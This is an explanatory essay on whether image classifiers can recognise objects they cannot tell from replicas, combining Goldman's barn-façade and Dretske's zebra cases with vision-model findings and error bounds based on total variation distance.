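# Can a vision system recognise objects if it cannot tell them from replicas?

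## Recognition, replicas and the argument from failure

Object recognition is identifying things by how they look, such as seeing that a building is a barn or that a person is a particular neighbour. Philosophers study it as a source of knowledge, and computer scientists build systems that do some version of it from camera images. Replicas raise a problem for both. If a system labels barns correctly but also labels a painted barn front "barn", it isn't obvious whether it recognises barns and mistook the painted front for one, or never recognised barns at all.

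### The barn-façade case

The standard example comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) describes a man called Henry who is driving through the countryside with his son and naming the things they pass, including a barn. The barn is real, and Henry sees it clearly and has time to look. Most people would say he knows it is a barn. Goldman then adds that Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry hasn't come across one yet, but if a façade had stood where the barn is, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman expects readers who learn this to take back the claim that Henry knows it is a barn.

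Henry's eyesight, his evidence and the barn are the same in both versions, so the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief can't explain the change of verdict. Goldman explains it by proposing that a person knows something by perception only if he can distinguish the actual situation from the relevant possible situations in which it is false. Somebody could have put up a fake barn in any district, but the façades make the possibility that Henry is looking at one relevant. Not every philosopher shares the verdict. *Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons* (2014) describes intuitions about fake barns as "notoriously less stable" than intuitions about the cases with which Edmund Gettier attacked the traditional account in 1963, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the verdict alone.

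In a version of the case with a camera and a classifier in Henry's place, the system outputs "barn" for the barn and then, as it continues into the district, for the façades as well. Unlike Henry, who makes no mistake, the classifier mislabels the façades. The objection to it is also much broader. Goldman denies Henry one item of knowledge, whereas the objection to the classifier is that it doesn't recognise barns, which Goldman never argues about Henry.

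Whether a classifier has beliefs is a separate question that matters little here. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) treats the classifier's output as its belief, which is enough when the question is which outputs it gives for which inputs. Goldman himself thought his account applied to simple machines. He suggested that it is natural to say an electric-eye door "knows" someone is coming, because it has a "way of telling" in that objects in front of it change its internal state. It would be odd to add that the door has good reasons. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) later adapted the façade case into an experiment on machine predictions, to examine whether reliability is enough to make a prediction knowledge.

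### From pixels to a label

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. Course slides from Virginia Tech use the CIFAR-10 dataset, whose small colour pictures each consist of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a function f(x, W), where x is the image and W is a set of adjustable numbers called weights. It outputs a score for each of ten classes. Training changes W step by step until the function gives the outputs its designers want on 50,000 labelled pictures. Another 10,000 pictures serve as the test. Modern networks do the same job with millions or billions of weights.

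A common last step is softmax, which Brown, in *Visual Classification 1*, covers alongside simpler linear methods. It turns the scores s into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a roadside classifier has four labels and gives a barn the scores cow 0, tractor 1, silo 3 and barn 6. Softmax converts these to a probability of about 0.94 for "barn". A façade that looks slightly less like a barn might lower the barn score to 5.8 and leave the others unchanged, which still gives "barn" about 0.93. The classifier picks the label with the highest score, so it labels both objects "barn". It has no "façade" label, so any label it gives the façade is wrong. Its designers could make it withhold a label whose probability falls below some threshold, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would still label this façade "barn".

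Some newer systems, such as CLIP, a model of images and text, let users write the labels. In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) tested CLIP on toys, statues and drawings. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding (512 numbers in the version they used), and its text encoder does the same for phrases. A phrase's score is its cosine similarity with the picture, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. The phrase with the highest score becomes the label. A user can therefore offer "a photo of a real cat" and "an image of an object that looks like a cat" as rival labels without retraining the model.

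Goldman's account of a human perceiver has much the same structure. The first part of the mechanism turns sensory stimulation into percepts, the second turns percepts into beliefs, and either can be too coarse. If an encoder gives barns and façades the same embedding, no choice of labels will separate them. If the embeddings differ but the final step ignores the difference, the system has the information it needs and doesn't use it. Both faults can produce the same wrong label, but they would need quite different repairs.

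### Kinds and individuals

"Recognition" covers several tasks in computer vision. Lecture slides from UNC distinguish detection ("where are the people?"), identification ("is that Potala Palace?") and sorting objects into categories. For the camera on the country road, detection means finding where in the frame a barn is, classification means deciding what kind of thing is there, and re-identification means matching it to one particular barn, such as the one the camera passed last Tuesday.

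Ordinary English does not clearly separate the last two. Dietz (2022), in *Recognition*, notes that "I recognize that car!" has two readings. The speaker may mean a particular vehicle, perhaps his own, or may mean that he can tell what kind of car it is, such as a 1957 Ford Thunderbird. On the first reading, Dietz argues, recognition requires more than identification. Someone who realises that the ship seen through one window is the same ship seen through another has identified the one with the other, but hasn't thereby recognised it. To recognise the ship, they must match what is now in view to a stored representation from an earlier encounter, and Dietz adds that the match must amount to knowledge.

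Abid (2023), in *Recognition is an Interface Between Perception and Cognition*, similarly distinguishes type-recognition from token-recognition and tentatively concludes that each can occur without the other. A person meeting a cousin's dog for the first time can see that it is a dog. A person can also be sure that the brownish shape running through the trees at dusk is the creature that ran there yesterday, without making out that it is a dog.

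This matters for replicas because the same object can be genuine for one task and a replica for another. Suppose Maria owns a 1957 Thunderbird, and somebody repaints a second one to match and fits copies of her number plates. A system meant to name car models is right to output "Thunderbird" for either car. A system meant to open Maria's garage only for her car makes an error if it accepts the copy. The argument below concerns recognition of kinds, and the barn façade is a replica in that sense because it isn't a barn.

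### Having a capacity and exercising it

A recognitional capacity is a standing ability to identify things of a kind, or one individual, by how they look. The capacity can last for years, but each exercise of it happens at a particular time. Dietz notes that "recognise" behaves grammatically like "win" because it marks a moment of success, and nobody recognises a thing for an hour. The sentence "the system recognises barns" can therefore describe what happened in one frame of video, or an ability the system has even when it is switched off.

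The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), in its 2025 revision, illustrates the difference with a tennis player. A trained player who is miles from a court, without racquet or ball, still has the general ability to serve. She lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. The entry also separates abilities by how wide a range of circumstances they cover. A player who can serve only on a good court with hardly any wind has a general ability all the same, but a local one. A classifier that sorts barns from everything else in ordinary farmland and goes wrong among façades might be like her. (The entry reserves "ability" for agents and gives mere objects dispositions instead. "Capacity" here is meant loosely enough to cover both.)

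It is less clear whether the system is exercising a capacity to recognise barns when it labels a façade "barn". The philosopher Alan Millar holds that one exercises an ability only by succeeding, so on his view it isn't. Carter disagrees in *Exercising Abilities*. He imagines Paul, a pole vaulter who needs to show that he can clear ten feet. A rival has told Paul that the bar must be at thirteen, and he clears thirteen. Carter thinks Paul has exercised his ability to clear ten feet, although he didn't jump a ten-foot bar. If one can exercise an ability without doing the very thing it is an ability to do, the façade label could count as an unsuccessful exercise of the capacity. On either view, a single failure doesn't prove that the system lacks the capacity.

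### Replicas, spoofs and adversarial examples

A genuine object is a member of the kind, or the particular individual, that the system is meant to recognise, such as a barn with four walls and hay in it. A replica is something else that somebody made to look like one, such as Goldman's façades or the toy animals in the collection that Cohen and colleagues put together.

A spoof is a replica, picture or recording that someone presents to a system so that the system will accept it as genuine. A printed photograph of a phone's owner, held up to the phone to unlock it, is a spoof. A replica is a spoof only if someone uses it for this purpose. Goldman doesn't explain why anyone built the façades, so as far as his story goes they are replicas but not spoofs.

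NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker modifies to make a model give the prediction the attacker wants, while keeping them similar to the originals by some measure of distance. Human viewers often can't see the modification. In one of NIST's examples, a vision system classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The system's answer changes even though the object is still a genuine stop sign. The façade case differs because the system gives the same answer after a fake has replaced the genuine object.

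### The argument

The case against the classifier runs as follows.

1. A system recognises barns only if it can tell barns from things that are not barns.
2. Among façades, this system accepts façades as barns.
3. So it cannot tell barns from things that are not barns.
4. So it does not recognise barns, here or anywhere.

Each line of the argument sounds reasonable on a first reading, but the conclusion is very strong, and it applies to people as well as to the classifier. Goldman stipulates that travellers "invariably" mistake the façades for barns. If we replace "this system" with "this driver", the premises are as plausible as before, and it follows that no driver on that road recognises barns, even at home in a county with no façades. Few people would accept this. Either the argument is wrong or people recognise far less than they think.

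The comparison with drivers defends the classifier only when the replica would also fool people who saw it from the same place for the same length of time. A person can usually see at once that a toy, a statue or a drawing is not the real animal, so the comparison doesn't excuse a system that accepts those. A driver with doubts can also stop the car and walk round the back to check.

One could challenge the argument's use of "can tell". Goldman specifies that the façades are indistinguishable to Henry from his vantage point on the road, and he notes that a person's powers of discrimination can improve with training and decline with age. A classifier that can't distinguish barns from façades in images taken from the road might do so in images taken from a drone. Line 2 is about the system's labels, but the encoder might register the missing back wall in some way, and the final step might discard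 that information. The system would then be able to tell barns from façades in one sense but not in another.

A second objection concerns the phrase "things that are not barns", which may change meaning between line 1 and line 3. If it means every possible non-barn, line 3 follows from line 2, but line 1 sets a standard that no human being meets, since somebody could in principle build a fake good enough to fool any observer. If it means the non-barns found on ordinary farms, such as silos and cowsheds, line 1 is plausible, but mistakes about façades don't establish line 3. Goldman takes a middle course and counts only relevant alternatives, but he leaves open whether a person's circumstances determine which ones are relevant. If they do, the same classifier could pass in one county and fail in the next, and the words "or anywhere" in line 4 would have to be removed.

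The argument's last weak point is the inference that a system that fails in one setting lacks the capacity to recognise objects. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of barns "barn" and, because it can't tell them apart, 95% of barn façades too. In a district with 100 barns and no façades, it applies the label to 95 barns and, ignoring other errors, is right every time. In a district with 100 barns and 300 façades, it applies the label 380 times and is right 95 times, or 25%. The classifier's weights are the same in both districts, so its failure in the second doesn't by itself show that it lacks the capacity, just as a tennis player who has left her racquet at home still has the ability to play.

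But that defence doesn't work for every classifier. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) contrasts typical Gettier cases, where the luck lies in the environment, with a model that relies on the wrong features, where the luck lies in how the model forms its answers. A classifier that outputs "barn" for anything red beside a gravel track will accept the façades just as readily as one that responds to the shape of the roof and doors. The first classifier's correct answers in the ordinary district were lucky too, and line 4 may well be true of it. The façades alone can't distinguish the two classifiers, but a grey barn in an open field or a red bus on a gravel track probably would.

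## When two objects are indistinguishable to an observer

The argument against the classifier depends on what it means to be unable to tell two things apart. Goldman gives an exact account of this for human perceivers by correcting a simpler one that is too strict.

### Twins, a dachshund and a wolf

Sam sees Judy on the street and correctly takes her to be Judy. She has an identical twin, Trudy, who might well have been there instead. If Sam regularly gets the twins right, he has some visual way of telling them apart, even if he can't say what it is. But if he often confuses them, he would have taken either twin to be Judy, so he was right only by luck. Goldman concludes that in that case Sam doesn't know he is looking at Judy, although his belief is true.

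This suggests a simple test for whether someone knows by looking that a thing is a barn, or a dog, or Judy. He doesn't know it if he would still believe it in some relevant situation where it was false.

Goldman rejects the test because of an imagined case. Oscar is standing in a field, looking at a dachshund called Dack, and believes that he sees a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar tends to mistake them for malamutes or German shepherds. If Wiley the wolf had been there instead of Dack, Oscar would still have believed he was seeing a dog, so the test implies that he doesn't know that Dack is a dog. But Dack looks nothing like a wolf, and Oscar's tendency to mistake wolves for dogs seems a poor reason to deny that he knows Dack is a dog.

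The wolf would have produced the same belief through a very different appearance, while Trudy would have produced it through almost the same one. Goldman calls an alternative like Trudy a perceptual equivalent.

### The definition

Goldman describes a perceptual situation by three items, written (b, J, R).

- b is the object, such as the barn in front of Henry.
- J is the complete set of properties that the object has by itself at that moment, such as its shape, its colour, its material and whether it has a back wall.
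- R is the relation between the object and the perceiver. It covers their distance, which way each of them faces, and the surroundings, including the light and anything in between. In one of Goldman's examples the perceiver stands 20 feet from the front of the object, in moonlight, with nothing opaque in the way.

An alternative situation is another triple, (c, K, R\*), which can differ from the actual one in any of the three items. The object might be different, as when Trudy is there instead of Judy, or the same object might have different properties, as when a blue ball has been painted green. The properties have to be complete because a description like "not a barn" also fits a cow, so it leaves open what the thing would look like.

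Suppose now that b gives a perceiver S a percept P at time t, and that P makes S believe that b has some property F, such as being a barn. For that perceiver, at that time and with respect to that property, Goldman counts the alternative (c, K, R\*) as a perceptual equivalent exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. If c had the properties K and stood in relation R\* to S, it would give S some percept P\*.
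2. P\* would make S believe that c has F.
3. If P\* and P differ at all, the differences play no part in causing S's belief.

Wiley meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Goldman supposes that Oscar classifies dogs by matching what he sees to several stored patterns. The pattern that Dack matches includes a long body, small size and droopy ears. These features helped cause Oscar's belief, and he would not have seen them in a wolf.

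The third condition also lets two percepts differ and still count as equivalent. Suppose Judy's and Trudy's eyebrows have different shapes, and Sam's percepts reflect the difference. Sam wouldn't take a face without eyebrows for Judy's, but he has never learned to connect her with eyebrows of a particular shape, so the shape plays no part in making him think "Judy". If the percepts don't differ in any way that affects his belief, Trudy is a perceptual equivalent of Judy for Sam, even though his visual system has registered the difference in their eyebrows.

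Equivalence is relative to the observer because the twins' mother can easily tell them apart. It is relative to time because Sam could learn about the eyebrows next week, or his eyesight could get worse. It is also relative to the property in question. A white façade and a red barn may be equivalent for Henry relative to being a barn, but not relative to being red, since the façade wouldn't make him believe it was red.

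The definition doesn't require c to lack F. Another real barn of the same design, seen from the same distance, is a perceptual equivalent of the first one and doesn't undermine Henry's knowledge. On Goldman's account, an equivalent defeats knowledge only if it is a relevant alternative and its object lacks F. He imagines a device that bends the light from Wiley so that Oscar seems to see a dachshund. The resulting situation would be a perceptual equivalent of the actual one, but it is so unusual that most people wouldn't count it as relevant.

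### The same definition for a classifier

For a classifier, the encoder's features again stand in for the percept, and the label stands in for the belief. R becomes the lighting and the camera's distance and angle. The observer is a particular network, and the time matters because retraining changes the network's weights.

The third condition is harder to apply to classifiers. In the earlier example, a façade had a barn score of 5.8, compared with 6 for the real barn, and still got the label "barn". The features that lowered the score helped to produce the label, so on a literal reading the façade differs from the barn in a causally relevant respect and isn't a perceptual equivalent. No façade short of a perfect copy would then count against the classifier. Goldman probably wouldn't want this, since his first, looser statement requires only a "sufficiently similar" experience. A workable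 version for classifiers would have to ignore differences too small to bring the label close to changing, and any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

The definition also covers three situations that an engineer would want to distinguish. The camera may deliver the same input for a barn and a façade, the encoder may be too coarse to separate them, or the final step may ignore what the encoder provides.

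| Where barn and façade become the same | What could still separate them |
|---|---|
| In the input | No algorithm that uses this input |
| In the encoder's features | A different encoder on the same input |
| Only at the label | A different final step on the same features |

If an object and its replica produce identical input, no algorithm can tell them apart from that input. A deterministic program must return the same label for both. A program that makes random choices might return different labels, but those choices can't depend on which object is present.

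Whether two pictures are indistinguishable depends on whether "the input" means the original picture or the version a model receives. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) proves that some visibly different pictures, with different correct answers, become identical in preprocessing, the step that converts a picture into the format a model takes. Averaging could cause this. If preprocessing replaces two neighbouring pixels with their mean, then pixels of 100 and 200 become 150, and so do two pixels of 150. No model that receives only the result can tell the pictures apart, though a program that worked from the originals could. The reverse can happen with text, when two strings of characters look identical to people on a screen but reach a language model as different sequences.

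When the inputs differ but the features match, the encoder is at fault. The standard examples are "CLIP-blind pairs" in a test set called MMVP. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes them as pictures that get nearly the same embedding from CLIP, the image and text model introduced above, but clearly different ones from another encoder, DINO. CLIP is here in Sam's position and DINO in the mother's. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 12.59% for one version of CLIP on a test made from such pairs. Training that pulled CLIP's embeddings towards those of DINO's successor raised this to 15.56%, which still left most of the failures in place. The embeddings in these pairs are close but not identical, so a more sensitive final step might recover some of the difference. (Model metamers, which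 researchers construct so that a network responds to them internally as it does to a natural image, are a deliberate version of the same fault.)

### Differences that register and change nothing

Sam's eyebrow problem corresponds to the last row of the table, where the features differ but the label is the same. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) gave an early demonstration of this case in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five and trained a network on the five coarse labels until its features for each label seemed to have collapsed together. The small variation that remained was enough to reconstruct the original ten classes by clustering. A network trained to label both barns and silos "farm building" may therefore still represent them differently.

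Recent vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show a similar gap. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that a question was about. He then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the blur from the features of each model's vision encoder. Across six models, the probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the same 83 samples, the blur changed the models' top answers in only 2% to 11% of cases.

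That evidence is a little weaker than it looks. Zhang chose the 83 samples because blurring had barely changed the output of one of the six models, which partly explains that model's low rate. The top answers of the other five changed on 6% to 11% of the samples. An unchanged answer also isn't always a mistake, since a blurred image of a dog still shows a dog.

A closer parallel to Sam comes from a matching task in which the model does give wrong answers. Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, showed models a picture of four squiggles with one marked, then a second picture with exact copies of the four in new places, lettered A to D. The models had to give the letter of the marked squiggle's copy. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, got 41% right, where guessing would get 25%. A probe on the model's internal state just before it answered got 64%.

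Zhang then edited that internal state. Removing the component that the probe relied on, or making it two or four times stronger, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Like the eyebrow shape in Sam's percept, the difference was present but had no detectable effect on the answer. However, Zhang edited only one layer, so the same information might have influenced the answer by another route.

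Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found a related pattern in three models on twelve benchmarks. The evidence for the right answer was readable from the models' middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers.

These faults can sometimes be repaired by changing very little of the model. On a harder task, matching corresponding points on two different objects of the same kind, Zhang found that the model's representation of the pictures contained the necessary information, but the information didn't reach the stage that produces the answer. Training 0.02% of the model's parameters, in the part that compares the two pictures, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 percentage points without any change to the camera or the vision encoder. If barn classifiers have faults of this kind, their labels would fail to distinguish barns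 from façades even though most of the system that produces the labels does distinguish them.

### How well any method could do

Identical inputs are rare. Even two photographs of the same barn, taken a second apart, differ in many pixels because of noise and changing light. Differences between images help a system tell barns from façades only if they correlate with whether the object is a real barn, and checking this requires comparing whole populations of barn and façade images.

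Let P(x) be the probability that a genuine barn produces image x, and Q(x) the probability that a replica does. A rule accepts some images as genuine and rejects the rest. Write a(x) = 1 if it accepts x and a(x) = 0 if it rejects x. The rule can make two kinds of error. False rejection is the share of genuine objects that it rejects, and false acceptance is the share of replicas that it accepts:

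$$\text{FR} = \sum_x P(x)\,(1 - a(x)) = 1 - \sum_x P(x)\,a(x), \qquad \text{FA} = \sum_x Q(x)\,a(x)$$

Adding them gives

$$\text{FR} + \text{FA} = 1 - \sum_x a(x)\,[P(x) - Q(x)]$$

To make this as small as possible, the rule should accept every image that genuine objects produce more often than replicas do, because each of these adds a positive amount to the last sum. It should reject every image that replicas produce more often. The last sum then reaches its largest possible value, which is called the total variation distance between P and Q:

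$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \sum_{x:\,P(x) > Q(x)} [P(x) - Q(x)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The two forms agree because P and Q each add up to one, so P exceeds Q on some images by exactly as much in total as it falls short on the others. It follows that for any rule whatever,

$$\text{FR} + \text{FA} \;\geq\; 1 - \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof of the same result and notes that the rule just described attains the limit. Random choices don't help, because they only let a(x) take values between 0 and 1, and the best value for each image is still 0 or 1. If P and Q are the same, TV is 0 and the errors add up to at least 1, and a rule that accepts every image achieves a total of exactly 1. If no image could come from both a barn and a replica, TV is 1 and a perfect rule exists.

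Suppose a photograph shows sky through an upper window for 70% of façades, which have no interior, and for 10% of barns, which may have openings on both sides. These façades are less convincing than Goldman's. If this is the only difference between the two populations, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and the two error rates of any rule must sum to at least 0.40. Rejecting every photograph that shows sky reaches this minimum, with a false rejection rate of 0.10 and a false acceptance rate of 0.30.

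The 30% of façades that don't show sky look just like the barns that don't. In Goldman's terms, each of these façades is a perceptual equivalent of a genuine barn for any observer who has only the photograph. The two populations still differ considerably, so a vision system may be unable to tell a particular façade from a particular barn but mostly able to tell façades from barns.

The limit applies only to the sum of the two error rates, and a user may care much more about one error than the other. A rule that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless. In the sky example, a user who wants to accept fewer than 30% of the façades must also reject some barns that show no sky. If the rule rejects half of the sky-free images at random, false acceptance falls to 0.15 but false rejection rises to 0.55.

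The same measure applies at each stage of the system. Suppose the encoder registers the sky in only half of the pictures that show it, for barns and façades alike. In its features the cue then appears for 35% of façades and 5% of barns, TV drops to 0.30, and the sum of the errors can't go below 0.70 for any final step. If the final step labels everything "barn", TV at the label is zero. Processing can never raise TV, because any rule that works on the features can also be applied to the image by computing the features first. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Improving a later stage therefore can't recover a distinction lost at an earlier one, such as the camera or the encoder.

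### More looks and other sensors

A second look can help considerably. Suppose the system takes two photographs of an object that is either a barn or a façade. Suppose also that, for each type of object, the chance of seeing sky in the second photograph doesn't depend on whether there was sky in the first.

| Sky visible in | Barns | Façades | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither photograph | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
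| One photograph | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Both photographs | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Choosing the likelier kind in each row gives the smaller error, so the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.28. This means rejecting anything that shows sky at least once, which wrongly rejects 19% of barns and accepts 9% of façades. With five such looks, the smallest sum is about 0.11.

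Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this effect to argue that people can nearly always detect machine-written text if they collect enough of it. As long as TV for a single sample is above zero, TV for n independent samples approaches 1 as n grows, and the gap shrinks exponentially. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two texts instead of one raised its score from 73% to 97%, on a scale where 50% is guessing. The models that wrote the texts are old now, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. If P and Q are identical, however, TV stays at zero and collecting more samples doesn't help.

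It also depends on the looks being independent, and looks from a parked car are not. If sky shows through the window in one photograph, it will show in the next one taken from the same spot, and the smallest sum will stay at 0.40. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to samples that depend on one another, and find that detection then requires more samples. Hundreds of video frames of a barn from a fixed spot may provide little more evidence than one photograph.

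Moving the camera changes R in Goldman's triple, and so changes P and Q. As a camera moves past a real barn, the near corner shifts against the far one, which doesn't happen with a barn painted on a flat board. A depth sensor would also expose the board. It might not expose a façade with a full three-dimensional front, because from the road it measures only the surfaces facing it, and those could match a real barn's. Touch would distinguish papier-mâché from timber, and driving round the back would expose the façade. An extra reading never makes the best achievable sum worse, since a rule can ignore it, but it helps only if genuine objects and replicas differ in what it measures.

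Resolution has had a measurable effect on a related task, detecting AI-generated pictures. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on medical pictures at three sizes, then trained six detectors to distinguish the generated pictures from real ones. Most detectors did comparatively badly at 32 × 32 pixels, and all were very accurate at 128 × 128. The larger pictures were also harder to fake because they contained more detail, so the result isn't quite equivalent to pointing a sharper camera at one façade.

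Researchers disagree about how far apart P and Q are for the best fakes. Aczel and colleagues call the contest unwinnable because a generator can keep improving until its pictures have the same distribution as real ones. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) states the 1 − TV limit for AI-generated images too, but maintains that detection is always possible. It relies on a "likelihood-gap hypothesis" that the two distributions differ by more than some fixed amount. The two sides disagree about whether good enough fakes would close that gap, so the hypothesis can't settle the dispute. The mathematics gives the best possible result for a given P and Q, but finding out what P and Q are requires measuring real replicas.

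Q can also change suddenly, because it depends on who makes the replicas. Goldman's variant of the twins case shows why this matters. Sam, who has never been able to tell the twins apart, hits his head in a fall and from then on takes someone for Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. By coincidence, Judy develops such a mole on the same day. Sam can now separate the twins perfectly, but Goldman doubts that he knows Judy when he sees her. Trudy could have had a mole as well, and Sam's habit has nothing to do with his experience of either twin. Goldman adds that such a habit must have "an appropriate genesis", which he admits is vague. A classifier that rejects façades only because one builder painted them all the same shade of white is in a similar position. TV may be close to 1 for that builder's façades, but the classifier will fail when he changes his paint.

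### The mix of barns and façades

The share of "barn" labels that are correct depends on how many barns and façades there are, as in the earlier district with 300 façades, but P and Q don't.

A system that labels every barn and every façade "barn" has a false rejection rate of 0 and a false acceptance rate of 1 wherever it is. Its label is right 98% of the time in a district with 98 barns and 2 façades, and 20% of the time in one with 20 barns and 80 façades. If π is the share of barns among the objects it meets, the share of "barn" labels that are correct is

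$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FA}}$$

For this system the formula reduces to π. The system's label adds no information about an object beyond the district's mix of real objects and replicas, so the 98% comes from that mix. Aczel and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for image detectors. When fakes and real images have the same distribution, no detector can be right more often than one that always names the more common kind.

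A system that rejects any object showing sky in a single photograph does better, but how often its "barn" labels are right still depends on the mix of barns and façades. Among the 98 barns and 2 façades, the labels are right 99.3% of the time. Among the 20 barns and 80 façades, the system accepts 18 barns and 24 façades, so its labels are right 43% of the time. Using two independent photographs raises that to 69%.

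Overall accuracy, which also counts correct rejections, can make the better system look worse. With 98 barns and 2 façades, the rule that uses the sky is right about 89.6% of the objects, because it wrongly rejects about ten barns to catch one or two façades. A rule that accepts everything is right about 98% of them. With one photograph, the cue improves accuracy only when barns make up between 25% and 87.5% of the objects. Below that range, rejecting everything is more accurate, and above it, accepting everything is. A developer who trains a classifier for accuracy where façades are rare may therefore get one that ignores the sky in the window, even if its encoder registers the sky every time.

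## Which fakes a recogniser must be able to rule out

According to line 1 of the argument, a system can recognise barns only if it can tell them from non-barns. On a single occasion, this means the camera recognises the barn in front of it only if it could have told that barn from the other things that might have stood in its place. How hard this condition is to meet depends on which other things count.

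### Every possible fake

If recognising an object required ruling out every possible fake, nobody would recognise anything. Walking round the back of a building wouldn't expose a fake with four walls, and touching the walls wouldn't expose a film set built of timber. Each check rules out some fakes and leaves more elaborate ones. Goldman likewise argues that if knowledge required people to eliminate every logically possible alternative, they would know nothing about matters that could have been otherwise. Descartes couldn't rule out that he was asleep in bed and only dreaming that he sat by the fire. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world might have begun five minutes ago, with a population that "remembered" a past that never happened. Similarly, somebody might have cut a camera system's cable and be feeding it a recording.

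Goldman's façades are useless as barns, but a copy with four walls, a roof and room for hay would be a real barn, whatever its builder intended. By contrast, a woman who matches Judy in every visible respect, as her twin Trudy might, still isn't Judy. A system that recognises individuals by sight can therefore never rule out every possible fake.

### The zebra and the disguised mule

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known reply in *Epistemic Operators* (1970). A father at the zoo tells his son that the animals in a pen are zebras. He is right, he knows what zebras look like, and the sign on the pen says "Zebras". Most people would say he knows what the animals are. But the zoo could have disguised some mules with paint, and the father hasn't asked the keepers or looked closely enough to spot a fraud. Dretske concludes that the father knows the animals are zebras, even though he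 doesn't know that they aren't disguised mules. To know they are zebras, he has to rule out only the relevant alternatives, and at an ordinary zoo disguised mules aren't among them.

This has a price, because Dretske has to accept three claims that seem not to fit together.

1. The father knows that the animals are zebras.
2. He knows that a zebra is not a disguised mule.
3. He does not know that the animals are not disguised mules.

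Suppose a father at the zoo knows that the animals in front of him are zebras, and that zebras aren't mules. Normally a person who knows two such things can put them together and so come to know that the animals aren't disguised mules. Dretske denies that this always works, but many philosophers think the principle is too important to give up. Some reply that the father does know he isn't looking at mules, because he knows how zoos are run. Others say that once somebody raises the possibility of disguised mules, it's no longer true to say that he knows the animals are zebras.

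A classifier makes Dretske's position easier to accept. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that whenever the system outputs "zebra", it also outputs "not a disguised mule". The inference is valid, and at a zoo with no disguised mules the second output is always right. But if the zoo then disguises a mule well enough, the system will give both outputs for the mule too. The second output is therefore useless as a check for disguised mules, even when it is right, because the system would produce it whether or not one was there. The first output is still useful for telling zebras from antelopes.

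If Dretske is right, line 1 should say that a system recognises this barn, here, only if it can tell the barn from the *relevant* things that are not barns. The camera in ordinary farmland can then meet this condition without being able to detect façades. But it is difficult to say what makes a façade relevant.

### Façades in Sweden

Goldman asks whether Henry must be able to tell his barn from a façade if there are no façades in his district but some in Sweden. He also asks about a case where a single façade once stood in Sweden but has since gone. Most people would probably answer no, at least in the second case. It is much harder to say how close a façade must be before Henry has to be able to rule it out.

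Goldman describes two views of what determines the relevant alternatives. On the first, the meaning of "know" includes rules that take us from a full description of Henry's circumstances to one correct set of alternatives, even if nobody can state what that set is. On the second, there are no such rules, though speakers are more likely to take an alternative seriously if it is probable in the circumstances or closely resembles what actually happened. Their own situation affects them too, so someone who has just come out of a class on Descartes may take the possibility of dreaming more seriously than usual.

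Goldman describes two versions of the second view. In one, a speaker's assumptions about the alternatives help determine what she asserts, so a sceptic who denies that Henry knows and a passenger who says he does would not be contradicting each other. Goldman objects that a speaker with no definite set of alternatives in mind would then apparently assert nothing, which seems too strong. He is more attracted to the other version, in which "Henry knows it's a barn" is vague and a speaker can make it more precise by saying which alternatives she means.

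A problem for the first view is that the share of façades depends on the area considered. The district described earlier had 100 barns and 300 façades, so façades make up 75% of the barn-like objects there. If the rest of the county has another 9,600 barns and no more façades, the share for the whole county is 3%. In a country with a million barn-like objects and no further façades, it is 0.03%. Henry's barn is in all three areas, so a full description of his circumstances would include all three figures, and nothing in that description obviously picks out one of them.

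A defender could answer that the right region is wherever the observer might easily have been looking. This helps with some cameras. For a camera in a moving car, the objects along its likely routes matter. If the camera is fixed on one barn, façades down the road hardly matter, but it does matter whether someone might replace that barn with a façade. However, "might easily" is about as vague as "relevant", so the defender still has no exact boundary.

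### The same camera in four places

The two views give different results for a camera that labels barns correctly and can't tell them from façades.

| Façades where the camera works | If circumstances fix what is relevant | If the speaker's context helps to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not relevant, so the camera can recognise the barn | Most speakers ignore them, though an engineer planning a wider launch may not |
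| Rare | Depends on an unknown threshold | Depends on who is asking, and why |
| Common | Relevant, so the camera does not recognise the barn | Most speakers who know of them count them |
| Made by an opponent | Relevant if someone could easily put one there | Speakers with something to lose count them |

The first view implies that the same camera can pass in one county and fail in the next. This is less odd if the claim is about one occasion, since whether a throw wins a game also depends on things outside the thrower.

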